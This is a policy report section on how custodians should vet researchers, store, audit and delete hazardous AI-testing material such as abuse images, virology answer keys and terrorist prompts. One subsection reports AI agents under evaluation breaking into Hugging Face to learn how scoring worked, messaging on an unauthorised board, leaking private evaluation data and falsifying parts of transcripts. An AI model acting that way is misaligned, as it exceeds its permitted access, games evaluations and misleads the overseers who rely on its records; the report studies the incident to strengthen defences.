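### An excuse, a permission or a clearance

A tester who relies on section 58 can start work immediately and does not have to reveal the project to the government. This suits independent researchers, including those whose findings might embarrass a ministry or a large company. But the tester risks a police officer, prosecutor or jury seeing the work differently.

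| | Reasonable excuse | Prior authorisation | Security clearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Section 58 | Britain's planned CSAM testing scheme | Restricted Data |
| Who decides, and when | Police and courts, after the event | A minister, before the test | The government, before access |
| Main risk to the tester | Arrest despite a good reason | Breaking a condition | Losing access |
| Who can publish the results | The tester, within the law | The tester, subject to any conditions | The government decides what to release |

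Authorisation is not yet an option for terrorist material because Britain's testing scheme does not cover terrorism offences. A clearance gives the most certainty about access but the least freedom to publish. It also lets the government choose who tests a model, which is awkward if the government is a customer of the developer or is in a dispute with it.

Using a list of indicators, as the NNSA did, could reduce the number of people who need these protections. The agency kept the secrets and gave engineers only what they needed to build a filter. Counter-terrorism police could similarly give developers a list of warning signs drawn from manuals and attack plans, then check the resulting filter against the originals on police computers. The engineers would not have to hold a manual, but they would still need a reasonable excuse for any useful instructions that their own tests produced.

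## How are researchers vetted, and what does vetting miss?

A custodian, a regulator or an AI company vets most researchers who want restricted data or a less restricted AI model, without a government security clearance. The vetting usually has six steps.

| Step | What the checker examines | Who usually checks | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Email address, video call, government identity document | Custodian or AI company | An impostor uses someone else's documents or account |
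| Institution | Employment contract, the employer's mission | Custodian, company or regulator | A genuine expert without an employer cannot qualify |
| Purpose | Project plan, funding, need for the data | Expert committee, company or regulator | A plausible plan hides another aim |
| Agreement | Signed terms on use and sharing | Lawyers on both sides | The user signs the terms and ignores them |
| Monitoring | Number and pattern of requests | Custodian or company, sometimes with the employer | Misuse looks like ordinary work |
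| Withdrawal | Breaches, changes of job or project | Custodian, company or regulator | The user keeps a copy, or a company cuts off a critic |

A researcher can pass identity and employment checks and still misuse the data. In the Cambridge Analytica affair, an academic at Cambridge University passed data on millions of Facebook users to a political consultancy. Data holders therefore also need to monitor how researchers use the data and be able to withdraw access, though withdrawal achieves little once a researcher has a copy.

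### NTI's checks for biological AI tools

In January 2026, NTI proposed a managed-access framework for biological AI tools, which are models trained on biological data to make predictions or designs. The framework controls who can use these tools, whereas the biosecurity data levels would control the data that goes into them.

The checks depend partly on how dangerous the tool is and whether the user downloads it or reaches it through an application programming interface (API). An API lets people send requests to a model that stays on the developer's computers.

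| Risk level | Example of a tool | Needed to download the model | Needed to use it through an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Nothing | Nothing |
| 2, low | A general model of proteins or genomes, not tested in a laboratory | Identity and affiliation | Nothing |
| 3, medium | Designs variants of one gene-therapy virus that evade immunity | Identity, affiliation and a reason | Identity and affiliation |
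| 4, high | Learned from dangerous pathogens' genomes, with new experiments to validate it | Identity, affiliation and a specific project | Identity, affiliation and a reason |

A developer can check basic identity automatically with an email address or phone number, and affiliation with an institutional address or a website. If the user must also have a reason for access, the developer asks for a call or a government identity document, and looks for publications, conference talks or an employer with a relevant mission. To check a specific project, the developer might examine grant documents or contact a colleague who knows the user's plans.

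NTI adapted these checks from the ones used by companies that make DNA to order. For risky orders, those companies go further than NTI's highest level and often ask for a biosafety officer's signed approval. NTI's lighter checks are reasonable because a DNA company ships physical material, while a biological AI tool supplies only a design. They would be harder to defend for a tool that controls laboratory robots, and NTI accepts that such tools may need more oversight.

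Above the lowest level, API users face lighter checks than people who download the model, because the developer can monitor API users and cut them off. Someone who downloads the model avoids these controls and can also remove its safeguards. But lighter checks make sense only if the monitoring works, and NTI concedes that many monitoring methods are underdeveloped. Counting requests, for example, is much less likely to reveal someone who needs only a few designs than someone who sends thousands of requests.

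Developers also have to decide which level their tool belongs to. NTI gives three reasons to consider a higher level: the tool uses new experimental data, it produces designs unlike anything in nature, or it works across many organisms. The organisations NTI interviewed had often judged risk case by case with little guidance. Two developers could put similar tools at different levels, and an applicant whom one refused could apply to the other.

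The checks should vary with the risk a tool poses. Suppose that 10,000 people apply to use a tool and 10 of them intend harm. If a check stops 8 of the 10 but wrongly refuses 5% of everyone else, it turns away about 500 honest applicants, or roughly 60 for each harmful one it stops. That may be acceptable for a tool that could help someone design a pandemic virus, but not for one that predicts how proteins interact.

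Running the checks also takes staff and money. US national laboratories told NTI that they already had the staff, computers and lawyers to do it. A small organisation with sensitive data on DNA screening expected to spend time vetting each user and possibly pay legal fees. A small foundation had avoided formal checks because it mostly dealt with people it already knew, an approach that would not work for a tool with users worldwide. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* argues that academic laboratories are unlikely to adopt the framework, partly because hosting a model costs money for as long as people use it. NTI suggests that funders pay for shared platforms, which could vet users for many tools.

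### Europe's vetted researchers

Under the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), a regulator vets the researchers, so companies do not choose who studies them. Article 40 lets approved researchers obtain non-public data from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must use it to study systemic risks, such as the spread of illegal content, or measures to reduce those risks.

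Most of the services concerned are social networks, shops and other websites, but in August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine. OpenAI has until the end of December to comply with the extra duties, according to Telecompaper's *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act*. Researchers may then have a legal route to some of OpenAI's internal data, such as data on how it moderates content. Article 40 gives access to data, so it would not authorise anyone to red-team the model.

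Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish regulator, summarises seven conditions in *Vetted Researcher Data Access*. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and promise to publish their results free of charge. They must show that they can keep the data secure and confidential. The project must concern systemic risk in the EU, and the data must be necessary for the project and proportionate to its purpose.

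The procedure comes from the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025):

1. The researchers apply through an online portal, either to the regulator in their own country or to the one where the platform has its EU base. The regulator in the platform's country makes the final decision.
2. That regulator has 80 working days to decide, unless it gives reasons for needing longer.
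3. If it approves the project, it tells the platform what data to provide, by when and how. It can require the researchers to work inside a secure environment without taking the data away.
4. The platform may ask for changes on the grounds that it cannot access the data or that sharing it would create significant vulnerabilities. The regulator rules on this request. Commercial interests may justify tighter security but do not automatically justify a refusal.
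5. A platform that still disagrees can ask for mediation at its own expense. The regulator does not have to take part.

Mediation can add 65 working days: 5 to request it, 20 to start it and 40 to finish it. With the first 80, that makes 145 working days, or nearly seven months, not counting the time spent on the platform's original objection. After approval, the Irish regulator monitors whether researchers keep to the terms and can withdraw access at any time, according to Matheson's *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*.

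#### The first applications

In *If at first you don’t succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe their own failed application for TikTok data on paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election. Their team was two computer scientists and a legal scholar from two Dutch universities. The team applied on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened, and the Irish regulator rejected the application on 19 February 2026 because it failed five of the seven conditions.

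The applicants failed to prove that they were university researchers because their documents were not in English or Irish, the only languages the Irish regulator accepts. They had applied through the Dutch regulator and expected Dutch administrative law to apply, but the Irish regulator was responsible for the decision.

Sending a contract in the wrong language has no bearing on whether someone will protect data. The other failures were more substantial, and included the team's security measures and its reasons for wanting the data. Goanta and Iamnitchi had followed the standards that satisfied their research funders, and two of the team had taken part in a pilot for Article 40. They accept that they applied too early, before much official guidance existed, and they defend strict safeguards for such sensitive data. They advise future applicants to involve their university's data protection,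 security and legal staff from the beginning. This is much easier for a large university than for a small institute.

Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) reported a Commission official saying at about the same time that no researcher had yet obtained access. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act in Search* (Bruns, 2026) summarised a mid-September conference talk by Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute. She said that regulators had still not approved any applications and that they asked applicants several rounds of questions before considering approval.

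More than ten months without an approval is strong evidence of delay. Some of the delay may be temporary, since applicants and regulators are both learning a new procedure. There is no evidence yet on whether the scheme's checks prevent misuse, because nobody has received data through it.

### Programmes run by AI companies

AI companies write their own rules for giving approved users fuller access to their models. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* contains the current terms for organisations that want to use the company's mainline models for biology. Applicants must prove their identity, affiliation and authority to act for their organisation. The research must fit the organisation's mission, and after approval the organisation may do only the work described in its application.

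OpenAI also asks the organisation to confirm that it has controls against its own insiders. These include channels for reporting misconduct, periodic reviews of who has access, background checks where appropriate, and a named person responsible for insider threats. The organisation must report any suspected misuse within 24 hours. NTI's published checks for users include nothing like this. These controls are useful because a colleague may notice behaviour that does not show up in a log of requests. But they suit a pharmaceutical company much better than a laboratory of three people, where the person reviewing access may also be the main user.

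*GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes two tiers of access to OpenAI's specialised biology models. Discovery covers everyday work such as analysing data and planning experiments. Research covers frontier biology and requires a further review, even for organisations that already have Discovery. Once an organisation passes that review, OpenAI monitors it less strictly than it monitors Discovery users. The drawback is that these less closely monitored users have the most capable models.

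Security researchers can apply as individuals to OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which began in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added tiers for people willing to prove more about themselves, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. Since 1 September, individual members have also needed a hardware-backed passkey, a login credential tied to a physical device. Without one, their accounts return to ordinary access, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. The identity check establishes who opened an account and the passkey makes the account harder for a thief to use, but neither stops a verified user with bad intentions.

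Anthropic was more selective with Project Glasswing in April 2026. It gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, to a small group of organisations so that they could secure their software. This limits the number of people who could misuse the model, but other defenders have to wait for access.

All of these programmes are mainly for people who want a capable model for their own work, so someone who wants to show that the model is unsafe may not qualify. OpenAI's list of approved biology uses includes biosafety and biosecurity, which might cover testing a model for dangerous answers, but the list does not mention testing OpenAI's own safeguards.

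### Tests that break the terms of service

AI companies generally prohibit requests for harmful content, but red teams have to make them. A tester can therefore lose an account or be sued for breach of contract without breaking any law. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reported that companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal. A suspension also ends any other research that depends on the account.

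Longpre and colleagues report that some researchers responded by delaying their work, choosing milder topics or sharing their findings only with close contacts. They base this on informal discussions among themselves and their colleagues, so it shows that the problem exists but not how common it is.

Longpre and colleagues asked companies to make two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not take legal action against researchers who acted in good faith and followed its rules for disclosing flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it would not suspend their accounts for the research. To keep out malicious users posing as researchers, the paper suggested letting trusted universities or non-profits decide which accounts to protect, or giving suspended researchers a transparent way to appeal. With appeals, a company could keep its automatic defences and correct mistakes afterwards,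 but the researcher would lose access in the meantime.

Some companies have since made such promises, but these do not protect anyone from criminal charges. The trusted-access programmes provide part of a technical safe harbour, because they let approved users do work that the ordinary safeguards would block.

OpenAI's biology terms otherwise differ greatly from the 2024 proposal, in which Longpre and colleagues wanted companies to protect researchers. OpenAI may suspend or end access at its sole discretion, and the terms give the user no right of appeal. If someone uses the access in breach of the terms and a third party makes a claim as a result, the user's organisation has to cover OpenAI's costs, unless it is a government body that the law prevents from agreeing to this. A drug manufacturer might accept this liability as a normal business risk, but a small non-profit that deliberately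 looks for dangerous outputs might not be able to afford it.

### Applicants who are hard to verify

These checks favour senior scientists at well-known institutions. People NTI consulted warned that measures of legitimacy are often biased against newer and poorer organisations, particularly in the Global South. Checking publications and grants also disadvantages doctoral students, however careful they are.

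Some programmes explicitly exclude certain researchers. Article 40 requires affiliation to a research organisation, which rules out independent researchers, although applicants do not have to be based in the EU. OpenAI's academic plan for GPT-Rosalind is open only to laboratories at American universities, and the head of the laboratory or a designated lead must apply. A university laboratory in Kenya would instead need an institution with a suitable business agreement. OpenAI's cybersecurity programme is more open to independent researchers, but the company is also tightening restrictions on high-risk jurisdictions, according to SecurityBrief US. Honest applicants who live in those jurisdictions cannot overcome the restrictions by sending better documents.

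It is hard to know how many legitimate researchers these rules exclude, partly because people who can see they don't qualify never apply. OpenAI acknowledges in *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work. A biologist who cannot get approval still faces refusals from those safeguards.

To reduce the bias, NTI's framework lets a developer accept a reasonable explanation when an applicant lacks the usual credentials. One interviewee wanted a person, not an automated check, to judge such cases. This discretion would help a good scientist from an unfamiliar institute, but it would also help an impostor with a convincing story and give the reviewer's prejudices more influence. Hosted access is a safer way to include more people, because the developer can start with a low limit on requests and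 raise it as a user becomes familiar. It also helps scientists who lack the technical skill to run a model themselves.

Other people may qualify but prefer not to identify themselves. One NTI interviewee said some scientists might fear funding cuts or intimidation because of their research interests. NTI also heard that scientists abroad might find it hard to use a platform run by the American government. An independent body could hold the identity records and tell the government or company only that a user had passed vetting, but users would then have to trust that body.

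### Companies that choose their own critics

A company that vets its own testers can favour people who are unlikely to embarrass it. Longpre and colleagues reported a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI helped people get into its research programmes, while applicants without connections might never get a reply. This impression is weak evidence, and they note that a backlog of applications could explain some of the missing replies.

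A better comparison is the DSA's separate procedure in which researchers apply directly to platforms for public data. X has rejected about three-quarters of these applications, while TikTok has approved about three-quarters. The gap suggests that a researcher's chances depend heavily on the company, although the two companies may receive different kinds of application. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for breaking the Act. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) examines the decision's lessons for researchers' access to data.

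Regulators have less reason than companies to keep critics out, but in Europe they have so far been extremely slow. Longpre and colleagues suggested having universities or non-profits approve accounts. This might avoid both problems if several bodies had this power. A researcher refused by one could then try another. The company would have to accept their decisions, and any body that repeatedly approved people who misused their access would need to lose its power to approve accounts.

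### Insiders and casual misuse

Vetting relies mostly on what a person has already done, so it cannot predict which honest researchers will later become angry, careless or short of money. Monitoring may not catch them either, because a few harmful requests among hundreds of legitimate ones can look like part of the same project. OpenAI's 24-hour deadline helps only if the employer suspects something.

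The case for vetting is stronger against casual misuse. Someone acting on impulse would have to give a real name, and often an employer and an identity document, before sending a request. Many would probably give up, and anyone who continued would leave a record for investigators. Many of NTI's interviewees believed that simple registration could reduce risk without much burden on users. A few added that basic checks combined with an API would make it harder for bots to use a tool.

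This is plausible, but it is expert opinion, not a measurement of attacks prevented. Vetting a model's users also achieves much less if people can download a similar model without registering.

Vetting schemes could collect better evidence without much difficulty. Each could publish how many people applied, how long decisions took, how many applicants it refused and how many approved users it later cut off. It could also ask a second reviewer to reconsider a random sample of refusals, to estimate roughly how many honest people it turns away. These figures would still not reveal insiders who misused their access without being caught.

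## How should the material be stored, logged, audited and destroyed?

Vetting determines who may use restricted material, but the custodian still has to keep everyone else out, notice misuse and eventually delete the data. The table lists the controls for each stage, from a dataset's arrival to its deletion. Many come from standards that NIST writes for US federal agencies and that other organisations can choose to adopt.

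| Stage | What the custodian does | Reason | Published source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | Records each item's origin, legal status and hazard | Every later control depends on the category | FIPS 199, the US standard for categorising federal information |
| Storage | Encrypts the data on an isolated system | A thief or intruder gets nothing readable | REPORT Act |
| Access | Admits as few people as possible | Each extra person could leak the data or suffer from seeing it | REPORT Act; SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls |
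| Logging | Sends access records to a system that users cannot alter | Someone who misuses the data could otherwise erase the evidence | SP 800-53 |
| Export | Checks results before they leave | A result can contain the data | The five safes, a framework for data archives |
| Incidents | Requires staff to report suspected breaches promptly | A delay gives copies time to spread | SP 800-53 |
| Retention | Sets a date for deletion or review | Forgotten data can still leak | EU and British data protection law, for data about identifiable people |
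| Deletion | Removes the data, backups, keys and derived artefacts | One surviving copy defeats the purpose | SP 800-88, NIST's deletion standard |

### Classification, storage and logs

FIPS 199 grades information by the harm that would follow if it leaked or if someone altered it or blocked access to it. The grade does not cover whether holding the information is a crime, so a custodian of AI safety data needs a second label for legal status. An abuse image and an answer key about viruses might both get the highest grade for harm, but a company may have to report the image to the authorities and can lawfully keep the answer key for years. Chandramouli and Hibbard (2025) warn in *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, a draft of the deletion standard, that an organisation that has not identified its sensitive information will probably lose control of some of it.

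In the REPORT Act, the U.S. Congress requires NCMEC's contractors to use end-to-end encryption or an equivalent for both storage and transfer. The contractors' security must also be consistent with NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a general guide to managing security risks. The custodian should keep the encryption keys on a separate system so that an intruder who reaches the data does not also find the keys. Giving each dataset its own key also lets the custodian delete one dataset later, by destroying its key, without affecting the others.

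The people who run the data store should not also run the log, because an administrator who can edit both can hide almost anything. The log has to cover automatic processes as well as people, since a nightly backup also copies files. It should identify each file by number and leave out the contents, so that the log does not become another copy of the dangerous material.

A retention limit is easiest to set for illegal images, because a company that reports one in the United States generally has to preserve it for a year and then has little reason to keep it. But a laboratory may want to reuse its test questions on next year's model, so reviewing them yearly makes more sense than setting a fixed deletion date.

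### Deleting the copies, keys and models

Dragging a file to the recycle bin leaves most of it on the disk. Chandramouli and Hibbard describe three more thorough methods:

- **Clearing** usually overwrites the data using a device's ordinary commands. It protects against simple recovery tools.
- **Purging** makes recovery infeasible even for an advanced laboratory, but may leave the device usable.
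- **Destroying** makes recovery equally infeasible and ruins the device.

Clearing is a poor choice for abuse images because a forensic examiner might still recover them. It works especially badly on flash memory, which has spare areas that ordinary commands cannot reach. Overwriting a disk many times, once a common practice, adds very little protection. Even shredding suits only the least sensitive data, because modern devices store so much data in a small space.

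The fastest way to purge data is cryptographic erasure, which means destroying the encryption key and leaving the encrypted data behind. It can take a fraction of a second, and for cloud storage it may be the only workable method, because the customer cannot reach the physical disks. But it fails if anyone has a backup of the key. It also fails if the custodian turned on encryption after the data arrived, because unencrypted traces may remain. The custodian therefore has to plan for deletion before accepting any files.

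NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (2025) replaced the draft in September 2025. It keeps cryptographic erasure but refers organisations to other standards for the details of most other techniques. It also clarifies when organisations can rely on keys managed outside the device. Even a perfect deletion removes only the copies a custodian controls, as the surviving copies of LAION-5B show.

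Removing the data's influence from a trained model is harder than deleting the data. Kale and colleagues explain that retraining from scratch without the offending data is the most reliable method but prohibitively expensive. Cheaper methods try to erase a concept from the finished model, but they give only probabilistic guarantees, and cleverly worded prompts can defeat them.

Derived models are easier to find later if they are kept in one place from the beginning. *All of Us*, an American health research programme, lets researchers build models inside its online workbench but not take them out, according to the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025). If the programme later had to withdraw some data, it would know where to find every model trained on that data. The National Academies doubt that this arrangement suits biological data generally, because researchers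 cannot use the programme's data to train models elsewhere. That objection is reasonable for ordinary biology, but much weaker for a small collection of material that could help someone make a weapon.

### The five safes

British data archives use a framework called the five safes to decide whether researchers can work with confidential records. The UK Data Service applies it in its Secure Lab, where approved researchers analyse sensitive data, according to its *What is the Five Safes framework*. The framework consists of five questions, quoted here from the Five Safes website with their likely application to harmful material.

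| Safe | Question | Virus data and test questions | CSAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects | "Is this use of data appropriate, lawful, ethical and sensible?" | Works well | Works, but the answer on lawfulness may end the discussion |
| People | Can the users be trusted to use the data appropriately? | Works well | Being trustworthy does not make it legal to hold the images |
| Data | Is there a disclosure risk in the data itself? | Mostly fails, because the facts are the hazard | Fails, because a blurred face leaves an abuse image |
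| Settings | Does the facility limit unauthorised use and mistakes? | Works, but training AI models inside it is expensive | Works if the custodian may lawfully hold the images |
| Outputs | Are the results non-disclosive? | Works if the checker also asks whether a result could help an attacker | Totals can leave, but images cannot |

"Safe data" is the part of the Five Safes that applies least well to dangerous material, because the framework was designed to protect privacy. UK LLC's *The Five Safes Framework*, which covers a British collection of health and social records, defines making data safe as minimising the risk of identifying anyone, for example by removing names and dates of birth. An archive can do this and still have useful statistics, but removing the dangerous part of a protocol for growing a virus would leave nothing to test.

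The deeper problem with CSAM is that possession is a crime, and no amount of security makes up for the lack of a legal exemption. The five controls therefore can't compensate for one another as they are supposed to. HDR UK's *Five Safe Framework*, from Britain's health data institute, describes them as adjustable rather than on/off, so an archive with riskier data can use a more secure room or choose its researchers more carefully. Such adjustments work for virus data and harmful prompts, where the custodian balances risk against benefit.

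A British university needs a reasonable excuse to hold a terrorist manual. A documented project, trained staff and a secure store are good evidence that the excuse is genuine.

### How OpenSAFELY keeps the data in place

OpenSAFELY, the platform that runs researchers' code on English patient records, puts the five safes into practice. OpenSAFELY describes the procedure in its documentation:

1. An approved researcher writes the analysis and tests it on dummy data.
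2. The researcher sends the code to a secure zone, which operates within the domain of the organisation responsible for the records. The code runs there on the real data.
3. The researcher reviews the results inside the secure zone, using a tool called Airlock, and asks for permission to release them.
4. Output checkers confirm that the results contain nothing sensitive and fit the approved project. Only then can the researcher obtain them.

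Step 4 is necessary because even a table can reveal confidential information. For example, if a table shows that one person in a village has a rare disease, the neighbours may be able to work out who it is.

By the end of 2024, OpenSAFELY covered 58 million patient records and had supported 181 projects and 86 peer-reviewed papers, according to the Bennett Institute's *OpenSAFELY booklet 2024* (2024). These figures are good evidence that scientists can do a lot of useful work without taking the raw data away, but they don't measure how well the platform would resist a determined attempt to smuggle data out.

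Most of the procedure would also work for a test of dangerous knowledge. A custodian could keep virology questions and answers in the secure zone, let an outside team write its test code using harmless biology questions, and release only the scores. The checkers would have to block the release of the model's replies, since a correct reply could be as dangerous as the answer key. Each score also reveals a little about the answers, so the custodian should limit the number of runs.

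A custodian needs legal authority to hold data, whatever technology it uses. OpenSAFELY operates under formal directions from the Secretary of State for Health and Social Care, and the custodian of an abuse archive would need its own legal permission.

*The Data Airlock* (Rolan, Dalins and Wilson, 2022) describes a similar system, built in Australia, for data that outsiders may not access. The researchers work at Monash University and the Australian Federal Police, which can hold abuse images as evidence. According to CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, the data stays in secure vaults and only algorithms that someone has vetted by hand may run on it. OpenSAFELY's similarly named Airlock is instead for reviewing results. A custodian of abuse images would probably want to check both the code and the results, because code that looks harmless can still produce an output that contains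 an image.

### Auditing without looking

Auditors can do much of their custody checking by comparing numbers, without viewing the material. An outside auditor usually has no more right than anyone else to see abuse images, and a biosecurity auditor does not need to learn the contents of an answer key.

At intake, the custodian computes a cryptographic hash of every file and gives the list to the auditor. A year later, the auditor's program recomputes the hashes inside the secure system. A changed hash means someone altered the file, and a missing one means someone moved or deleted it. The same list can help find exact copies left on laptops and backup servers. An outsider could work out a short answer by hashing likely guesses and looking for a match, but the custodian can prevent this by mixing a secret key into each hash.

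Hashes can protect the access log as well. Each new entry includes a hash of everything before it:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, entryₙ)

Here H is the hash function, hₙ₋₁ is the previous hash and entryₙ is the new record. If someone changes an old entry, every later hash stops matching. An auditor who receives the latest hash each month can therefore detect a rewritten log without having read it.

Counting the files is a simpler check. If the custodian received 12,000 files, created 300 during tests and destroyed 2,300, it should hold 10,000. The auditor can also compare the access log with the list of approved people, projects and dates. If someone appears in the log after their project ended, that entry needs an explanation, whichever file it concerns.

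OpenSAFELY Jobs publishes a record of all activity on real patient data, including who ran which code and when. A custodian of dangerous material could publish dates, institutions and purposes, but would have to be more careful about publishing the code, which might reveal what the data contains.

None of this shows whether the custodian labelled the files correctly. Checking the labels requires opening some of the files, and an authorised body, such as a hotline for abuse images, can do this with a random sample. The formula for repeated attempts to defeat a training filter also gives the sample size. If 1% of the files are mislabelled, the checker needs to open 299 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one wrong label. If 5% are mislabelled, 59 are enough. With abuse images, aiming to detect a 1% error rate rather than 5% would expose an analyst to about 240 more pictures, so an auditor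 should have a good reason to demand it.

Finally, the auditor can test the system by planting a harmless file in the store and running a program that tries to export it. The system should block the export, log the attempt and alert someone, who should then respond. This test is worth doing because a documented control may not work in practice.

These checks cannot prove that nobody secretly copied the data before the audit began, for example by photographing a screen. They are also effective only if someone is required to act on the results. The REPORT Act requires NCMEC's contractors to promptly fix any problem found in their yearly independent audit. Technology companies that preserve reported images must follow the same NIST framework, but the Act does not require them to be audited.

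### When the system under test seeks the test data

Custodians have traditionally worried about thieves, careless staff and dishonest researchers. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the hosting platform Hugging Face. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines what happened. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt for the research group Redwood Research. The three spent six days at OpenAI and studied more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning.

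About 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on a board that OpenAI had not authorised, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Many had been given tasks that were impossible to solve as set, and looked for another way to pass. They had already worked out how to produce the required answers, but they wrongly assumed that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained them. The investigators concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scoring worked, rather than to steal answer keys.

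This conclusion is fairly well supported because it draws on what the agents wrote at the time. But there was so much material that the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, and they describe those agents as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though the investigators say that, except where they note otherwise, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

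Elastic, a security company, reports that Hugging Face found the only customer content the agents accessed was challenge solutions in five datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), some agents copied private evaluation data into a public dataset. If that data had included answers about making a virus more transmissible, the consequences would have been much worse, because anyone could have downloaded it before the platform noticed.

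#### What custodians can change

A laboratory should assume that a capable agent may look for the questions, the answers and the scoring program. It should keep all three on systems the tested model cannot reach, and not rely on telling the model to leave them alone. Uploading a hazardous answer key to a general-purpose hosting platform, even as a private file, now looks unwise.

The laboratory also needs a record that the tested model cannot change. Wijk and colleagues evaluated transcripts and found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of them, though always on a small scale. Those transcripts alone could have misled an auditor about what the agents did.

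Checking that each task has a solution would help too. OpenAI found that its models had never correctly answered 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on the message board during the incident. Removing impossible tasks, or letting a model say that it cannot find an answer, would give it less reason to look for one elsewhere, though it might still cheat on a task that was merely difficult.

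OpenAI responded slowly despite warnings. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI did not learn of the break-in until a week after it happened. By then, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) had publicly reported an attack by an unidentified system of AI agents.

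OpenAI acknowledges that one of its teams saw some of the unauthorised activity in late May, but that the people who led the response in early July did not understand its significance. A shared incident register might have helped them connect the two. METR has since urged AI companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. For tests that involve hazardous data, the person on call should also have clear authority to stop the run before investigating.

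### People who have to look

Someone still has to view some of the material to confirm a match, label an example or judge a model's output. The best-known evidence that this is harmful comes from the police. CIO's *AFP and Monash apply AI to protect investigators from child exploitation material* reports that post-traumatic stress disorder is far more common among police officers than in the general population, partly because they have to look at such images. Officers also find it harder to cope because they cannot talk to anyone about what they have seen.

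The comparison cannot isolate the effect of the images, because police officers also deal with violent deaths, car crashes and attacks on themselves. A better study would compare officers who review abuse images with similar officers who don't. Its results still might not apply to AI testers, who may see fewer images but may have written the requests that produced them. Kale and colleagues list the effect of AI-generated CSAM on red-teamers as an open research problem.

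Custodians can reduce unnecessary exposure without waiting for the answer. Monash University's *Over-exposed* reports that Monash and the Australian Federal Police developed software that sorts the files on seized phones and computers before an investigator sees them. Hash matching does this for known images, and remote execution lets engineers improve a detector without seeing the images.

However, sorting could easily increase an investigator's total exposure to abusive images if the employer responds by assigning more cases. Suppose an investigator used to look through 10,000 files, of which 200 showed abuse. If software removes the harmless ones, the investigator finishes much sooner but still sees the same 200, one after another. Employers should therefore limit how many abusive images each person views, as well as how many hours they work.

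Some review tools blur images until the reviewer chooses to reveal them. This seems sensible, particularly when a reviewer only has to confirm what kind of picture it is. But blurring may hide a detail the reviewer needs, such as a sign of the person's age, and looking at the picture twice could cancel the benefit. Kale and colleagues say that evaluating such features will require studies with the companies and testers who use them.

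Keeping the number of viewers small protects the children in the pictures as well as the staff. Researchers at Monash University, one of whom is both a survivor and a former police officer, consulted victims of abuse about how the authorities handle such images. The university's *Handle with care* reports their call for reform.

### One laboratory, three decisions

Suppose an AI company in California runs a public image generator and a chatbot, and has a safety team in California and London. The team has to decide what to do with an abuse image that appeared unexpectedly during a test, 200 expert-written virology questions with answers, and 5,000 prompts that ask for violent content.

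The tester closes the image file, does not repeat the prompt, and describes the image to the company's lawyer in words. The company reports it to NCMEC, using the Tech Coalition's template for test images. It then moves the file to an encrypted store that two named people can open, and keeps it for the year that US law requires. Nobody in London opens it, and nobody uses it to train a filter.

The company then searches its logs and backups for the file's hash and, with its lawyer's agreement, removes the extra copies. The test machine was not encrypted when the image appeared, so the company purges the whole disk. After a year it destroys the preserved copy and the key. If it later publishes test results, it counts the image separately from anything a customer generated, as the Tech Coalition recommends.

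The company may lawfully keep the virology questions, and wants to because it will need them to compare future models. It stores the questions and answers separately, with different keys. The model under test receives one question at a time, and a separate system grades the replies and releases only a total score. The company stores the replies as securely as the answers, since some replies may be correct.

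Before the first run, two virologists confirm that every question has an answer. The team reviews the questions each year and will delete them once every new model gets nearly all of them right. The team will keep the scores and the hashes so it can still show which version of the test each model took.

Most of the violent prompts are no worse than the plot of a crime novel, and the company can share them with vetted researchers. But 60 quote instructions from real attack manuals. The company moves those to a restricted store and registers the project, because British terrorism law applies to the London team. It publishes the number of prompts in each category and a few mild examples.

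The chatbot's replies to the other 4,940 prompts could still include working instructions, so the team scores them within 90 days and then deletes all but a small sample, which it keeps in the restricted store in case someone questions the scores. If the team trains a filter on the prompts, it adds the filter to the dataset's register so that whoever deletes the collection knows the filter exists.

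## What is lost when the evidence cannot be shared?

A secure store keeps dangerous material away from attackers, but also from scientists who want to check or build on a laboratory's results. Some want to repeat a test and see whether they get the same score. Some want to read the questions and judge whether the test measures what its makers claim. Others want to use the questions in new work, such as comparing two safeguards. How much of this they can still do depends on what the laboratory releases.

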